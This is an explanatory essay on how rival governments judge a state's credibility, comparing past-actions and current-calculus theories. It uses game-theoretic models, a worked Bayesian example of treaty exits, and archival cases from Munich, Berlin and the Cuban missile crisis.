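# How rivals judge a state's credibility: present interests and power, or its record of kept and broken commitments

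## The dispute and its terms

When one government threatens another or makes it a promise, the second has to decide whether to believe it. Scholars of international relations disagree about how governments decide. Some hold that they look at the other state's record of carrying out threats and keeping promises. Others hold that they look at its current power and what it has at stake, and pay little attention to its record. The disagreement goes back to the Cold War, when American leaders cited the country's reputation as a reason to fight in Korea and Vietnam. It matters again because the United States has left a series of international agreements since 2002, and because an American promise of restraint over advanced AI would be useful only to the extent that rivals believed it.

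### Terms

Credibility is the probability an observer assigns to a state carrying out a threat or keeping a promise. If a government threatens to fire on any ship that crosses a certain line, and a rival's admirals think there is a 30% chance that it will, the threat's credibility with those admirals is 0.3. Other observers may assign a different probability. Because credibility describes the observer's belief, a state can fully intend to fire and still not be believed.

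Resolve is how far a state will risk war or accept losses to get its way on an issue. It varies with the stakes, even when the state and its army are the same. In the 1950s nobody doubted that the United States would fight for California, but it was much less clear whether it would fight for Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast that the Chinese Nationalists held.

Reputation is what observers believe about a state's lasting traits because of its past behaviour. A government that has to pay extra interest on a fourth loan because it defaulted on the first three has a reputation among lenders. In *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), Yuji Maeda adds that a state's reputation is held by other people, not by the state itself. Their beliefs may be wrong or badly out of date.

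A threat is a warning of harm if the other side does something, or fails to do it. An assurance is a promise not to harm the other side. The two often go together. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" can stop a man only if he also believes that stopping will save him, since he has no reason to stop if he expects to be shot either way.

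### Schelling's argument that commitments hang together

Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on tied hands, traces the American problem to the years after 1945, when the United States took on security commitments around the world and had to persuade others that it would go to war to honor them. Schelling started by distinguishing the homeland from everywhere else. A threat to defend the homeland is credible on its own, but a threat to defend France or Formosa (now Taiwan) has to be made credible, because an adversary can see that the Americans might prefer not to fight.

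One remedy is to remove the option of staying out, which is now considered part of "tying hands." The small garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but its destruction would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. The other remedy is to stake the country's reputation. Schelling described American threats as interdependent. In his account, the United States tells the Soviets that it must react in one place because otherwise they would not believe that it will react in another.

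Schelling took the idea to its extreme by supposing that the United States let the Soviets have California, then attacked in full force when they reached for Texas. He joked that the Soviets could sue for breach of promise, since giving up California had all but told them they could have Texas too. Most places abroad matter far less to the United States than California does, so deterrence there depends on getting the adversary to treat them a little as though they were California. Retreat almost anywhere is therefore damaging, and a government cannot easily talk its way out of a commitment, because abandoning one means "the discrediting of other commitments" that it still wants others to believe. Schelling was concerned mainly with what the adversary would conclude. He thought it would be bad for Europeans or Latin Americans to think the United States cowardly, and far worse for the Soviet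 leadership to think so.

American leaders reasoned similarly. Harry Truman defended intervention in Korea in 1950 by arguing that an unanswered attack would invite aggression elsewhere. Schelling later wrote, in a passage that *Selling Schelling Short* quotes, that the United States had lost thirty thousand dead in Korea to save face rather than to save South Korea, and that it was "undoubtedly worth it".

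The argument mattered even more over Vietnam. *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*, an American policy document of 1964, stated that the rest of the world regarded the conflict as a "test case" of American capacity to help a country resist a communist "war of liberation". According to the domino theory, as NIDS recounts it, failure to intervene would discredit the American commitment against communism, and the countries of the region would all fall together. *Plan of Action for South Vietnam*, a Pentagon draft of March 1965, assigned 70 per cent of the weight among American aims to avoiding a humiliating defeat, which would damage the American "reputation as a guarantor"; 20 per cent to keeping South Vietnam and the neighbouring territory out of Chinese hands; and 10 per cent to a better and freer life for the South Vietnamese.

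These papers are good evidence of what American officials feared, but not of how anyone in Moscow or Beijing judged American threats. A government can worry a great deal about a reputation that its rivals ignore.

Schelling's position is also easily exaggerated. *Selling Schelling Short* argues that his critics read his remarks about the Soviet-American rivalry as a law for all states. Schelling said outright that the value of "face" is not absolute and that it is not worth preserving whatever the consequences. In his earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a bargaining reputation matters most in what he called continuous negotiations, where the same two parties expect to face each other again. And in *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling, who is usually associated with the case for reputation, argued from interests. He thought that if the NATO treaty lapsed, the American commitment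 to Europe would shrink somewhat, though not by much, because the United States could not let the Soviets overrun West Germany whether or not it had signed a treaty.

### Past actions theory and current calculus theory

The challenge came in the 1990s. Ted Hopf studied what Soviet leaders had learned from American behaviour in the Third World and doubted that they drew the lessons deterrence theorists expected. Jonathan Mercer offered a psychological reason for such doubts. People tend to attribute another party's unwelcome behaviour to its character and its welcome behaviour to circumstances. Observers welcome an enemy's retreat, so they attribute it to the situation and do not conclude that the enemy is weak. On this account, a state can gain a reputation for toughness among its adversaries but is unlikely to gain one for timidity.

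Daryl Press made the case for present power and interests. His doctoral thesis, Press (2001), compares two hypotheses. The "reputation hypothesis" holds that America's future enemies will judge its credibility by what it does today. Under the "power/interests" hypothesis, decision makers believe a threat when it serves important interests and the current balance of power allows the state to carry it out. In his book *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the two became past actions theory and current calculus theory. In the wording that *Selling Schelling Short* quotes, current calculus theory holds that leaders treat crises "as if they were sui generis" (one of a kind), and that commitments are credible if and only if enough strength backs them and weighty interests are at stake.

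The two theories differ most clearly after a state has broken its word. A government might threaten to retaliate if its rival closes a strait, then do nothing when the rival closes it. A year later, the same government threatens to retaliate if the rival seizes an island. Past actions theory predicts that the rival will discount the new threat because of the old one. Current calculus theory predicts that the rival will consider whether the government has the forces to retake the island and whether it cares enough about the island. If both are true, the rival will believe the threat despite the government's inaction over the strait. *Daryl Press in “The Atlantic”* (Marquez, 2014) quotes Press as saying that such threats "will be believed even if the country has bluffed in the past".

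The theories also disagree in the reverse case, where a state has honoured every commitment for fifty years and then lets its army decay. Under past actions theory it keeps some of its credibility, and under current calculus theory it loses it. When a state has a good record, great strength and large stakes, both theories predict that rivals will believe its threat, so such cases can't be used to choose between them. A useful test needs episodes in which a state's record and its present circumstances lead to different predictions. Press looked for such episodes in the Berlin and Cuban crises of 1958 to 1962. *The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) looks for them in German decisions during the appeasement crises of the 1930s. Both times, Press concluded that leaders had judged credibility by the present balance of power.

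How much follows from that depends on which version of past actions theory he was testing. *Selling Schelling Short* objects that he tested the extreme version, in which past behaviour determines credibility directly, without interacting with any other factor. In a 1997 survey of deterrence research, Paul Huth had already identified the weakest part of the interdependence argument as its claim that reputation has a powerful effect compared with the capabilities and interests in the case at hand. A rival may well treat the record as one factor among several, and evidence against the extreme version would not rule that out.

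The dispute spread beyond universities in 2013. Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line", and that August a sarin attack near Damascus killed about 1,400 people. Supporters of air strikes said that American credibility depended on a response. Opponents replied by citing Hopf, Mercer and Press, and some argued as though the research had settled the question.

### What scholars now agree on

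Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argued in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that setting reputation against power and interests is misleading, because past actions shape what observers believe a state's interests to be. A leader who says a rival cares too much about an island to give way is talking about interests, but may have formed that view by watching what the rival did last time. In *When the World's at Stake*, published by War on the Rocks, they also argue that sceptics infer too much from how leaders talk. Even if leaders discussed an opponent's capabilities and resolve more often than its past behaviour, that behaviour may still have influenced their assessment. Their statistical work on disputes between states reported that countries that had taken a hard line earlier faced fewer challenges later.

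By the end of the decade, opinion had moved a good way towards them. A review by Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, describes the recent books as an important step toward consensus that reputation matters in world politics, and credits them with working out when observers are most likely to rely on it. Yarhi-Milo was a party to the dispute, so the review is not quite neutral, but *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* also reports growing agreement that reputations exist and attach to both states and individual leaders.

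The review says that scholars know less about the psychology of the person doing the judging, and that the new literature still does not fully explain how people infer reputation. Observers within one government may also make these inferences differently. *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making* (2024), which draws on an experiment with more than 250 American national security officials, reports that diplomats match their advice to reputational considerations while military officers attend to the capabilities available. NIDS adds that nobody knows how quickly a reputation fades, or how a leader's reputation combines with that of the state. The second gap matters a good deal for a country that changes presidents, because if a broken agreement counts mainly against the president who broke it, the successor starts with a fairly clean reputation.

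The review also criticizes the field for being "rather myopically oriented toward reputation for resolve", to the exclusion of other kinds of reputation. This is the most serious of the gaps for anyone interested in treaties.

### Promises and reliability

Press's thesis opens with the familiar warning that if Americans do not carry out their commitments, nobody will believe their "threats and promises". He then tests how leaders assessed an adversary's threats. Most of the literature also focuses more on threats than on promises.

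Leaving an arms control agreement is different from backing down in a confrontation. The state has stopped keeping a promise to hold back, perhaps lawfully, since many treaties let a party leave on notice. A rival then has reason to doubt the state's next promise, but learns little about whether the state would fight for an ally. The rival might even decide that the state is bolder than it had seemed.

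A state's reputation for resolve differs from its reputation for reliability. A reputation for resolve is the belief that a state will run risks and accept losses to get its way. A reputation for reliability is the belief that it keeps its promises, even when breaking them would benefit it. The same act can raise the first and lower the second. *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (Brutger and Kertzer 2018) likewise treats reputation as having several competing dimensions, which citizens weigh according to their general outlook on foreign affairs.

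Schelling gave an old example of the second kind. Rome had declined to defend Saguntum, an allied town in Spain, against Hannibal, who destroyed it. When Roman envoys then asked another Spanish people, the Volciani, for an alliance, an elder advised them to look for allies somewhere that had never heard of Saguntum. He accused Rome of betrayal and concluded that nobody in Spain should trust its word. The Pentagon's phrase "reputation as a guarantor" falls between the two kinds, because a guarantor must be willing to fight and must also keep faith with the people it protects.

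Power is another reason findings about threats may not carry over to promises. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that power makes threats more believable and assurances less so. A very strong state can carry out its punishment, but it can also make new demands after the other side has complied. They cite Robert Jervis's view that, in the confrontation with Iraq in 2002 and 2003, the United States undercut its own threats by refusing to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up the forbidden weapons. They also cite Thomas Christensen's account of the Korean War, the standard example of a war fought to show resolve. In his account, the American advance across the 38th parallel in October 1950 convinced Mao Zedong of America's aggressive intent, and he dismissed the American promises of restraint that followed. Cebul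 and colleagues conclude that a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by leaving others alone after they have met its demands.

Press's formula therefore needs rewriting before it can apply to a promise. "Enough power and a weighty interest" describes a state that can carry out a threat and wants to. Rivals have more reason to believe a promise of restraint if the state has an interest in keeping it and lacks the power to break it safely. Schelling wrote that the assurance behind a demand such as "move back a mile and I won't shoot" is hard to demonstrate in advance, except perhaps through "a long past record of abiding by one's own verbal assurances".

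Even Mercer's psychological theory, which gives little weight to an enemy's retreat, suggests that breaking promises hurts a state's credibility. A broken promise is unwelcome to the party that relied on it, and observers blame unwelcome acts on character. None of this shows that governments actually judge promises by the record. They might consider only whether the other state will still want to keep its word when the time comes. But to estimate that, they would need to know more than its military strength.

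## When a record should change a forecast

A government trying to predict whether a rival will keep its next promise can count the rival's missiles and read the treaty, but it can't observe how much the rival's leaders mind breaking their word. It can only guess from what they did in the past. In the early 1980s, economists studying a puzzle about chain stores worked out when such a guess is reasonable.

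### Hidden types

Reinhard Selten, a German game theorist, imagined a chain store with a branch in each of several towns. In each town, one local firm is considering opening a competing shop. The firms decide in turn, and each can see what happened to the earlier ones. When a firm enters, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), Kreps and Wilson set the chain's payoff at 0 for sharing, −1 for fighting, and more than 1 when the firm stays away.

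Selten showed that a rational chain wouldn't fight the first few entrants to scare off the rest, though that looks like the obvious strategy. In the last town, it has nobody left to scare, so it shares the market. Because every firm can work this out, a price war in the second-last town can't keep anyone out of the last one, so the chain has no reason to start one. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) pointed out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even a firm that had watched the chain fight every previous entrant would still expect it to share the market.

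The chain's record doesn't help the firms forecast its behaviour here because they know exactly what it wants. Milgrom and Roberts wrote that without some doubt about this, past behaviour is "utterly irrelevant" to a forecast. Both papers made reputation matter again by adding a little doubt. In Kreps and Wilson's version, the firms think there is a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than share. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the ordinary payoffs. Game theorists call such hidden characteristics a player's type. In judging a state's credibility, the type that matters is how willing the state is to break its word when it would benefit from doing so.

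Even a small chance that the chain is strong can deter most entrants. Suppose the firms put that chance at 10%, and an entrant gains half a point if the chain shares and loses half a point if it fights. With 20 towns, in Kreps and Wilson's solution, the first 17 firms stay out. A weak chain would be ready to fight nearly all of them, because sharing once would reveal that it is weak and every later firm would enter. The eighteenth firm enters. By then a weak chain has only two more firms to deter, so it fights only one time in three. If the chain does fight, the remaining firms raise their estimate that it is strong from 10% to 25%.

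They would have learned nothing from a price war in the fifth town, because observers learn from conduct only when the types would have acted differently. Both types would have fought there, so the estimate would have stayed at 10%. Giving in would have cut the estimate to zero.

This applies to promises too. A government with many negotiations ahead of it has good reason to keep promises that are easy to keep, whatever its character, so rivals shouldn't be very impressed when it does. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, argue that a choice is more revealing when a leader cares a lot about the matter, because the leader is less likely to be acting just to build a reputation. They also think the choice has to involve sacrifices like those in the future case. One of their examples is Ronald Reagan's decision in August 1981 to fire 11,345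 striking air traffic controllers, which reportedly impressed Soviet officials. By the same reasoning, keeping an arms treaty through one year when doing so is very hard may be better evidence of reliability than decades of observing a treaty that forbade nothing anyone wanted to do.

### One exit, worked through

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The numbers below are invented, and the example assumes that a state is one of two types. A reliable state keeps a costly promise 90% of the time. An opportunist keeps it 40% of the time. A rival starts out 70% sure that the state is reliable, so its forecast for the next promise is

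0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

The state then leaves a treaty. There are two ways this could have come about. It could be a reliable state that left anyway (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07), or an opportunist that left (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18). Bayes' rule says that the new probability of "reliable" is the first number's share of the total:

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18) = 0.28.

Suppose a rival is 70% sure that a state is reliable, meaning it keeps 90% of its promises, and otherwise expects it to keep 40%. If the state breaks a promise, the rival should then be only 28% sure that it is reliable. The rival's forecast that the state will keep its next promise falls from 75% to 54% (0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.4).

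One exit lowers the rival's estimate so much because an opportunist is six times as likely to leave as a reliable state is. A kept promise is weaker evidence because a reliable state is only 2.25 times as likely to keep one as an opportunist is. Two kept promises after the exit would bring the estimate back to 66%, still a little below where it began.

These figures assume an ordinary exit. If the other side had been cheating, a reliable state might have left half the time. With an opportunist's chance of leaving still at 60%, the rival would end up 66% sure that the state is reliable, and the forecast would fall only to 73%. The 60% is a little low, because an opportunist would also be more likely to leave a treaty that the other side was violating. If its chance of leaving rises to 80%, the forecast is 70%. The forecast falls only slightly in either case, so a departing government gains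 a lot by persuading observers that the other side cheated. The accused party will be the hardest to persuade, because it knows whether it cheated.

A change of government also reduces the effect of a broken commitment. Suppose that half the time the new leaders are the same type as the old ones, and otherwise their type is drawn afresh, with the original 70% chance of being reliable. The rival's belief that the government is reliable then rises from 28% to 49%, and its forecast rises to about 65%. A good record counts for less in the same way. A rival that was 96% sure the old government was reliable would be only 83% sure of its successor. This is the type shift problem, in which the promiser's leaders and aims may change after it makes a promise.

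Finally, the stakes may be so high that both types would break their word 95% of the time. The rival then learns nothing about the state's type from an exit and remains 70% sure.

| What happened | Rival's belief that the state is reliable | Forecast for the next ordinary promise |
|---|---|---|
| No exit yet | 70% | 75% |
| Ordinary exit | 28% | 54% |
| Exit that a reliable state would have made half the time | 66% | 73% |
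| Ordinary exit, then a change of government | 49% | about 65% |
| Exit that both types would have made 95% of the time | 70% | 75% |

The last column assumes that the next promise is an ordinary one. If the overwhelming stakes apply to the next promise instead, the forecast is 5% however honest the rival thinks the state is, so even a spotless record does not raise it. A state that becomes far stronger after making its promise may face such stakes, which is the power shift problem.

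The arithmetic also doesn't settle what counts as breaking a promise. A state that withdraws from a treaty with notice, where the treaty allows it, has complied with its terms. Rachel Brewster, discussing Andrew Guzman's work on international law, separates a state's record of meeting its obligations from its standing as a "good global citizen". A state may have an excellent record and still be thought a poor citizen for refusing to join the International Criminal Court. A lawful exit might likewise leave the state's legal record intact. But a rival that disarmed because it expected the treaty to last will care less about whether the exit was lawful than about whether the next treaty will last.

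### The record inside the estimate of interests

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's central objection to Press is that past actions shape what rivals believe about a state's interests. Formal models with hidden types make this objection more precise. In these models, when a state backs down, observers conclude that it cares little about the issue or would suffer heavily from fighting. Leaders who have drawn that conclusion have no particular reason to mention the incident that led them to it.

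Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's best example is the Falkland Islands, which Argentina's military government invaded in 1982, confident that Britain would not respond with force. According to an account they quote, the foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had noticed that Britain had always negotiated over its old colonies since the Suez crisis of 1956, and that it had abandoned 600,000 British subjects in Rhodesia. After the landing, Argentine representatives kept saying that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them, but they no longer mentioned the earlier cases. A scholar who read only the papers written between the invasion and the British fleet's arrival would therefore find only an argument about interests.

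Britain fought, of course. The Argentine inference was a natural one, and it was wrong.

In *Calculating Credibility*, Press grants that if a leader uses an adversary's history of keeping commitments to judge its interests or power, that is evidence that reputations matter. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo complain that he mostly checks whether leaders cited past crises to justify their predictions, and spends much less effort checking whether that history shaped their judgments of interests and power.

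Even with that much conceded, the two sides still disagree, though on a narrower question than the original one. Suppose two states have the same forces, geography, trade and visible stake in an agreement, but one has walked out of three treaties and the other has never left any. Current calculus theory implies that a rival should trust the two about equally, while past actions theory implies that it should trust the first one less. The theories differ on how much doubt remains after a rival has looked at everything it can see in the present, and on whether the record then reduces it.

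Press could be right that rivals ignore a state's record even if every leader reasons perfectly, because a sensible rival would ignore it in any of three cases. Present facts might leave no doubt about the state's interests, as in Selten's chain store game. The stakes might push both types of state to the same choice. Or governments might change so often that old conduct describes people who have left office. We need archival, statistical and experimental evidence to tell which of these conditions hold, and how often.

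If every inference from past conduct to present interests counts as reputation, as the objection implies, the theory becomes very hard to refute, because governments learn nearly everything they know about each other from the past. Asking exactly what the rival concluded helps separate interest from reputation. After an arms treaty collapses, a rival might decide that the leadership that withdrew sees little value in limits on that weapon. That is a conclusion about an interest, and it should affect talks on similar weapons. If the rival instead decides that this leadership drops any commitment that becomes inconvenient, it has inferred a lasting trait, which should also affect talks on unrelated subjects such as fishing.

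### Why the record is hard to see during a crisis

James Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) explains why even an influential record may have few visible effects in a crisis. It models a crisis as four moves. A challenger decides whether to threaten. If it does, the defender decides whether to answer with a threat of its own. The challenger then decides whether to go ahead, and if it does, the defender decides whether to fight.

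The defender's record, its alliances and the rough size of its army are public before the first move. A sensible challenger considers all of them when deciding whether to start a crisis, so challengers deterred by a strong record never appear in a list of crises. Those that do appear knew about the record and went ahead anyway. During a crisis, leaders have more use for new information, such as who is mobilizing and what an envoy has just said.

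A made-up case shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that 100 governments are tempted to challenge a certain state. Eighty are opportunists that will back down if it answers firmly, and 20 are determined and won't. If the state has a weak record, all 100 challenge it, and 80 back down when it threatens them. If it has a strong record, the opportunists don't challenge it, and the other 20 don't back down. A scholar counting successful threats would find a success rate of 80% with the weak record and 0% with the strong one, even though the strong record prevented 80 crises.

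Scholars call the prevention of those 80 crises general deterrence, which discourages a challenge before any crisis has begun. A threat made once a challenge is under way is immediate deterrence. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) argues that evidence about one can point the wrong way for the other. In July 1914, Austria fully expected Serbia to reject its ultimatum and resist. Serbia mobilized almost at once, and its threat to fight was entirely believable, but it had no effect because the Austrians had already allowed for it. In the Venezuelan debt dispute of 1903, Germany had asked around in Washington and expected no American resistance. Theodore Roosevelt then gathered a very large fleet in the Caribbean. His threat was less believable than Serbia's, since it was far from certain that he would go to war with Germany, but the Germans agreed to arbitration because they had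 not expected the threat.

Fearon also concludes that a state that resisted a challenge for a while and then gave way may look tougher than an untested state, because the weakest types would not have resisted at all. This doesn't fit the simple version of past actions theory. Similarly, a government that stayed in a burdensome agreement for ten years before leaving has arguably shown more reliability than one whose promises have always been easy to keep.

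If Fearon is right, the main effects of a treaty exit should come early and be hard to spot. The rival would ask for tougher inspections at the outset, propose a smaller deal, or propose no deal. By the time the delegations meet, the terms would already reflect the lost trust, and the minutes may not mention the exit.

### Mercer on character and circumstance

In Mercer's account, rivals judge welcome and unwelcome acts by different standards, whereas an observer following Bayes' rule would use the same standard for both. They attribute an adversary's firm stand to its character and its retreat to circumstances, and only judgements about character carry over to the next dispute.

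Mercer was writing about resolve. If his theory is extended to treaties, a rival counts an exit against a state but gives it no credit for keeping promises, because the rival attributes welcome behaviour to circumstances. A state could therefore never earn or regain a reputation for reliability among its adversaries. In the worked example, the rival's belief that the state is reliable fell to 28% after the exit. If the state then kept its next five promises, the rival should be 96% sure by Bayes' rule that the state is reliable. A rival that reasoned as Mercer describes would still be at 28%.

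Some observers, however, may like the same withdrawal that others dislike. An ally that always thought the treaty a bad deal will welcome the exit and readily accept that the other side's cheating left no choice. On Mercer's account, one withdrawal can give a state a bad reputation with its rival without changing its reputation with its ally.

The distinction between character and circumstance may also matter less than Mercer thinks. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note that a situational explanation for one broken commitment might also apply to other cases. Suppose a rival believes that a president left a treaty only because the legislature would never pay for compliance. The rival blames the circumstances and thinks no worse of the president. But if the same legislature is still sitting, the rival has good reason to expect the next treaty to fail.

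### Tang and the problem of anarchy

Shiping Tang goes further than Mercer. As Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo summarize the argument, reputations for resolve cannot form at all because the international system is anarchic, with no authority above states to protect them or enforce their agreements. One possible reason is that a government might not survive misjudging an adversary, so it has to prepare for the worst whatever the adversary's record.

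Applied to treaties, this argument would mean that a state loses little trust by leaving one, since nobody was relying on its word. But governments do sometimes rely on treaties, giving up weapons and letting in inspectors under them. So the argument can't hold everywhere, and a small calculation suggests where it does.

Suppose a rival can spend 10 on extra defences to insure itself against a broken promise. Without them, it loses 30 if the state breaks its word. Before the exit in the worked example, the rival sees a 25% chance of a broken promise. Its expected loss is 7.5, which is less than the defences cost, so it trusts the state. After the exit, the chance is 46% and the expected loss is 13.8, so it buys the defences. If the possible loss is 1,000 instead, the expected loss is 250 before the exit and 460 after it, and the rival buys the defences in both cases. The exit lowers its opinion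 of the state just as much but doesn't change its policy.

Tang's conclusion is therefore most plausible for promises on which a state's survival depends, at least where some protection is available without too much sacrifice. It is much less plausible for ordinary agreements. Even when survival is at stake, the rival's beliefs could influence how much protection it sought.

### Separate reputations for separate subjects

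Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, start from the fact that the same state often keeps some treaties much more faithfully than others. This would be odd if reliability were simply part of a state's character, since an honest person is supposed to be honest in all their dealings.

In their explanation, every agreement has some value to a state, and the burden of complying with it rises and falls. A recession makes it harder to repay loans or keep tariffs low. A rebellion makes it harder for an oil producer to stick to its quota. The state defects when the burden exceeds the value. Suppose one treaty is worth 10 to a state and another is worth 50, and a shock raises the burden of each to 20. The state leaves the first and stays in the second. An observer who saw only the first exit has learned that the state did not value that treaty very highly, but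 has no new reason to worry about the other. If the state had left the treaty worth 50, its partners in the one worth 10 would have had good reason to worry.

Downs and Jones conclude that an exit should lower trust only in agreements that are exposed to the same kinds of shock and that the state values no more than the one it left. Over time a state acquires several reputations. The United States was behind on its United Nations dues but had paid its bills at NATO, and officials at each body planned around its record with them. NATO's members could fight Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia together while quarrelling over the banana trade. When a small group of Haitians stopped American troops from landing at Port-au-Prince, a policy maker reportedly called it a blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that he also suggested reassuring Germany about the American security guarantee.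 The Germans knew that Washington valued that guarantee more than its commitment in Haiti.

When a state leaves a missile treaty, a rival has good reason to doubt its word on another one, provided that the state doesn't value the second treaty much more highly and that it faces the same pressures on both. Leaving a climate agreement gives the rival little reason to doubt the state's word on missiles. Leaving an agreement may also cast doubt on more of a state's other commitments in security than in trade, because states get fewer chances to show that they keep security commitments and take longer to form separate reputations for them.

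When other states reduce cooperation with a state that broke a commitment, they may be punishing it rather than acting on lost trust. Downs and Jones suggest looking at where they reduce cooperation. States that no longer trust it will pull back where another broken promise would hurt them most, while states trying to force it to return to the agreement will pull back where doing so hurts it most. Sanctions on unrelated trade are usually meant to force a return, and are weak evidence of whether anyone expects the state to break its trade agreements.

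States that have just had a revolution are an exception. They lack a long list of separate records, so observers have to generalize from the new regime's first actions. In the worked example, new leaders who look like a sharp break with the past would escape much of their predecessors' record, but their own first exit may damage their credibility more widely than it would have damaged the old government's.

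Downs and Jones admit that their theory is demanding, since governments would have to track every state's reliability on each agreement and estimate how much the state values it. Governments may not be able to draw such fine distinctions. A rival that can't tell which treaties another state values has to rely on a cruder record, and leaving one treaty may then make that state's unrelated promises less credible.

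## What archives show about leaders in crises

Downs and Jones expect governments to track a rival's reliability separately on each subject. Scholars can check whether leaders do anything like this by reading the leaders' papers. In a crisis, officials have to guess what the other side will do next, and they often record their guess and a reason for it in minutes and memoranda, which historians can usually read a few decades later.

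Press takes a crisis in which one state threatens another and looks for passages where leaders of the threatened state predict what the other will do. If a minister says that the British will back down because they backed down last year, that supports past actions theory. If he says that they will back down because they can send only three divisions, that supports current calculus theory. Some remarks, such as "He's bluffing," support neither theory because they give no reason for the prediction.

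People don't always give their real reasons, so following a state's credibility over time also helps. If a state keeps failing to carry out its threats while its army grows, past actions theory predicts that rivals will believe it less, but current calculus theory predicts they will believe it more.

### Germany's view of Britain and France, 1938 and 1939

By the summer of 1939, Britain and France had a poor record of standing up to Germany. They had let German troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936 and accepted the annexation of Austria in March 1938. At Munich that September, they agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Past actions theory predicts that German leaders already doubted Allied threats in 1938, doubted them even more after Munich, and pointed to the earlier retreats as the reason. Current calculus theory predicts that their belief in those threats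 followed the military balance. Press concluded that German leaders believed British and French threats while the balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany.

The change between the two years can't show whether German leaders were judging the Allies by their record or by their power, because the Allies' record and relative strength both got worse. Press bases his case on the period when German leaders still took Allied threats seriously despite the earlier retreats, and on the reasons they gave.

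On 22 August 1939, ten days before the invasion of Poland, Hitler told his senior commanders why he expected the West to stay out. Most of *Hitler's Speech to the Commanders in Chief (August 22, 1939)* is about power. He told them that Britain could send at most three divisions to the Continent, had only 150 anti-aircraft guns and hadn't finished its naval programme for 1938. He said that French artillery was obsolete and that a falling birth rate had left France short of men. He expected a blockade to fail because Germany could get supplies from the east. He also considered British interests, saying that Britain had put 500 million pounds into China but wouldn't risk 8 million on Poland. This suggested to him that Britain didn't really want to support the Poles. He preferred to fight now because he thought all this might change in two or three years.

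Hitler's speech to his commanders strongly supports current calculus theory, but it also contains the lines "Our enemies are small fry. I saw them in Munich." These lines are a small part of a long speech, but they bear on one of its main arguments. The first factors Hitler listed were personal ones, including the lack of any exceptional leader in Britain or France, and he had watched the leaders of both countries give way at Munich. He reminded the commanders that his earlier gambles had succeeded. He also attributed Britain's talk of rearmament to its record, complaining that Germans had been telling the British they had lost their nerve over Czechoslovakia and that the British had responded with a propaganda campaign.

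In his speech to his commanders, Hitler relied far more on arguments about power and interests than on his opponents' past conduct, though his low opinion of them came partly from Munich. The speech is imperfect evidence of his private thinking, because he opened by saying that he wanted to strengthen the commanders' confidence, and he may have chosen arguments that would persuade them. His forecast that Britain and France would not fight was wrong, and both declared war on 3 September 1939.

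### Berlin, 1958 to 1961

The Berlin crises are a better test, because the Soviet Union kept failing to carry out its threats while its nuclear forces grew. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, so its American, British and French garrisons depended on routes across East German territory. As George and Smoke (1974) recount in *Deterrence in American foreign policy*, the city had gone almost ten years without a major crisis after the Soviet blockade ended in 1949. In November 1958, Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept a new status for West Berlin. If they refused, he would hand control of the access routes to the East Germans.

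Before the deadline of 27 May 1959, Khrushchev offered an indefinite extension, which Time's *Unity on Berlin* called a seeming concession. In 1960, after shouting threats at a press conference in Paris, he flew to East Berlin and told the East German communists that he would let the matter "ripen" for six or eight months, as Time's *Calculated Thrust* reported. In June 1961 he met John F. Kennedy in Vienna and demanded a solution by December, but in October he dropped that deadline too.

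Past actions theory predicts that Western officials would have heavily discounted the 1961 threat. Current calculus theory predicts that they would have taken it more seriously than the first, because the Soviet Union had become stronger. Press found in the American and British archives that years of unfulfilled threats had not damaged Soviet credibility, which grew between 1958 and 1962. He also found that officials did not use past Soviet behaviour to judge whether Moscow meant what it said.

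Other accounts of the crisis fit this description. Before the Vienna meeting, according to the historian Alan Brinkley, the American ambassador in Moscow warned Kennedy that Khrushchev might act alone on West Berlin if the talks made no progress. Refugees leaving East Germany through Berlin were damaging its economy, and according to a CIA history, American analysts feared that the flow would weaken Khrushchev inside the Kremlin and force him into hasty action. His own threats frightened more people into leaving. This argument about present interests gave analysts a reason to expect Soviet action in 1961 no matter how many deadlines had passed. In August the East Germans closed the border and began to build the Berlin Wall, though they left the Western access routes alone.

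Officials may still have learned from Khrushchev's behaviour since 1958. He returned to the subject of Berlin every time he dropped it, so he presumably cared about it. An official could have concluded from this record that Khrushchev badly wanted a settlement, which would make his next threat more believable, and that he was reluctant to risk war for one, which would make it less believable. If the official then wrote only that Soviet interests in Berlin were strong, a researcher would count the remark in favour of current calculus theory, even though it was based on Khrushchev's record.

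### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy and his advisers feared, among other things, that Moscow would move against Berlin if the United States attacked the sites or blockaded the island. The case should have favored past actions theory, which predicts that they would have discounted the danger because Khrushchev had been dropping his Berlin deadlines for four years. Current calculus theory predicts that they would have taken it seriously, because the Soviet Union could do the United States more damage than before. Press found that the crisis was consistent with the second prediction, and that Soviet credibility was higher in 1962 than in 1958.

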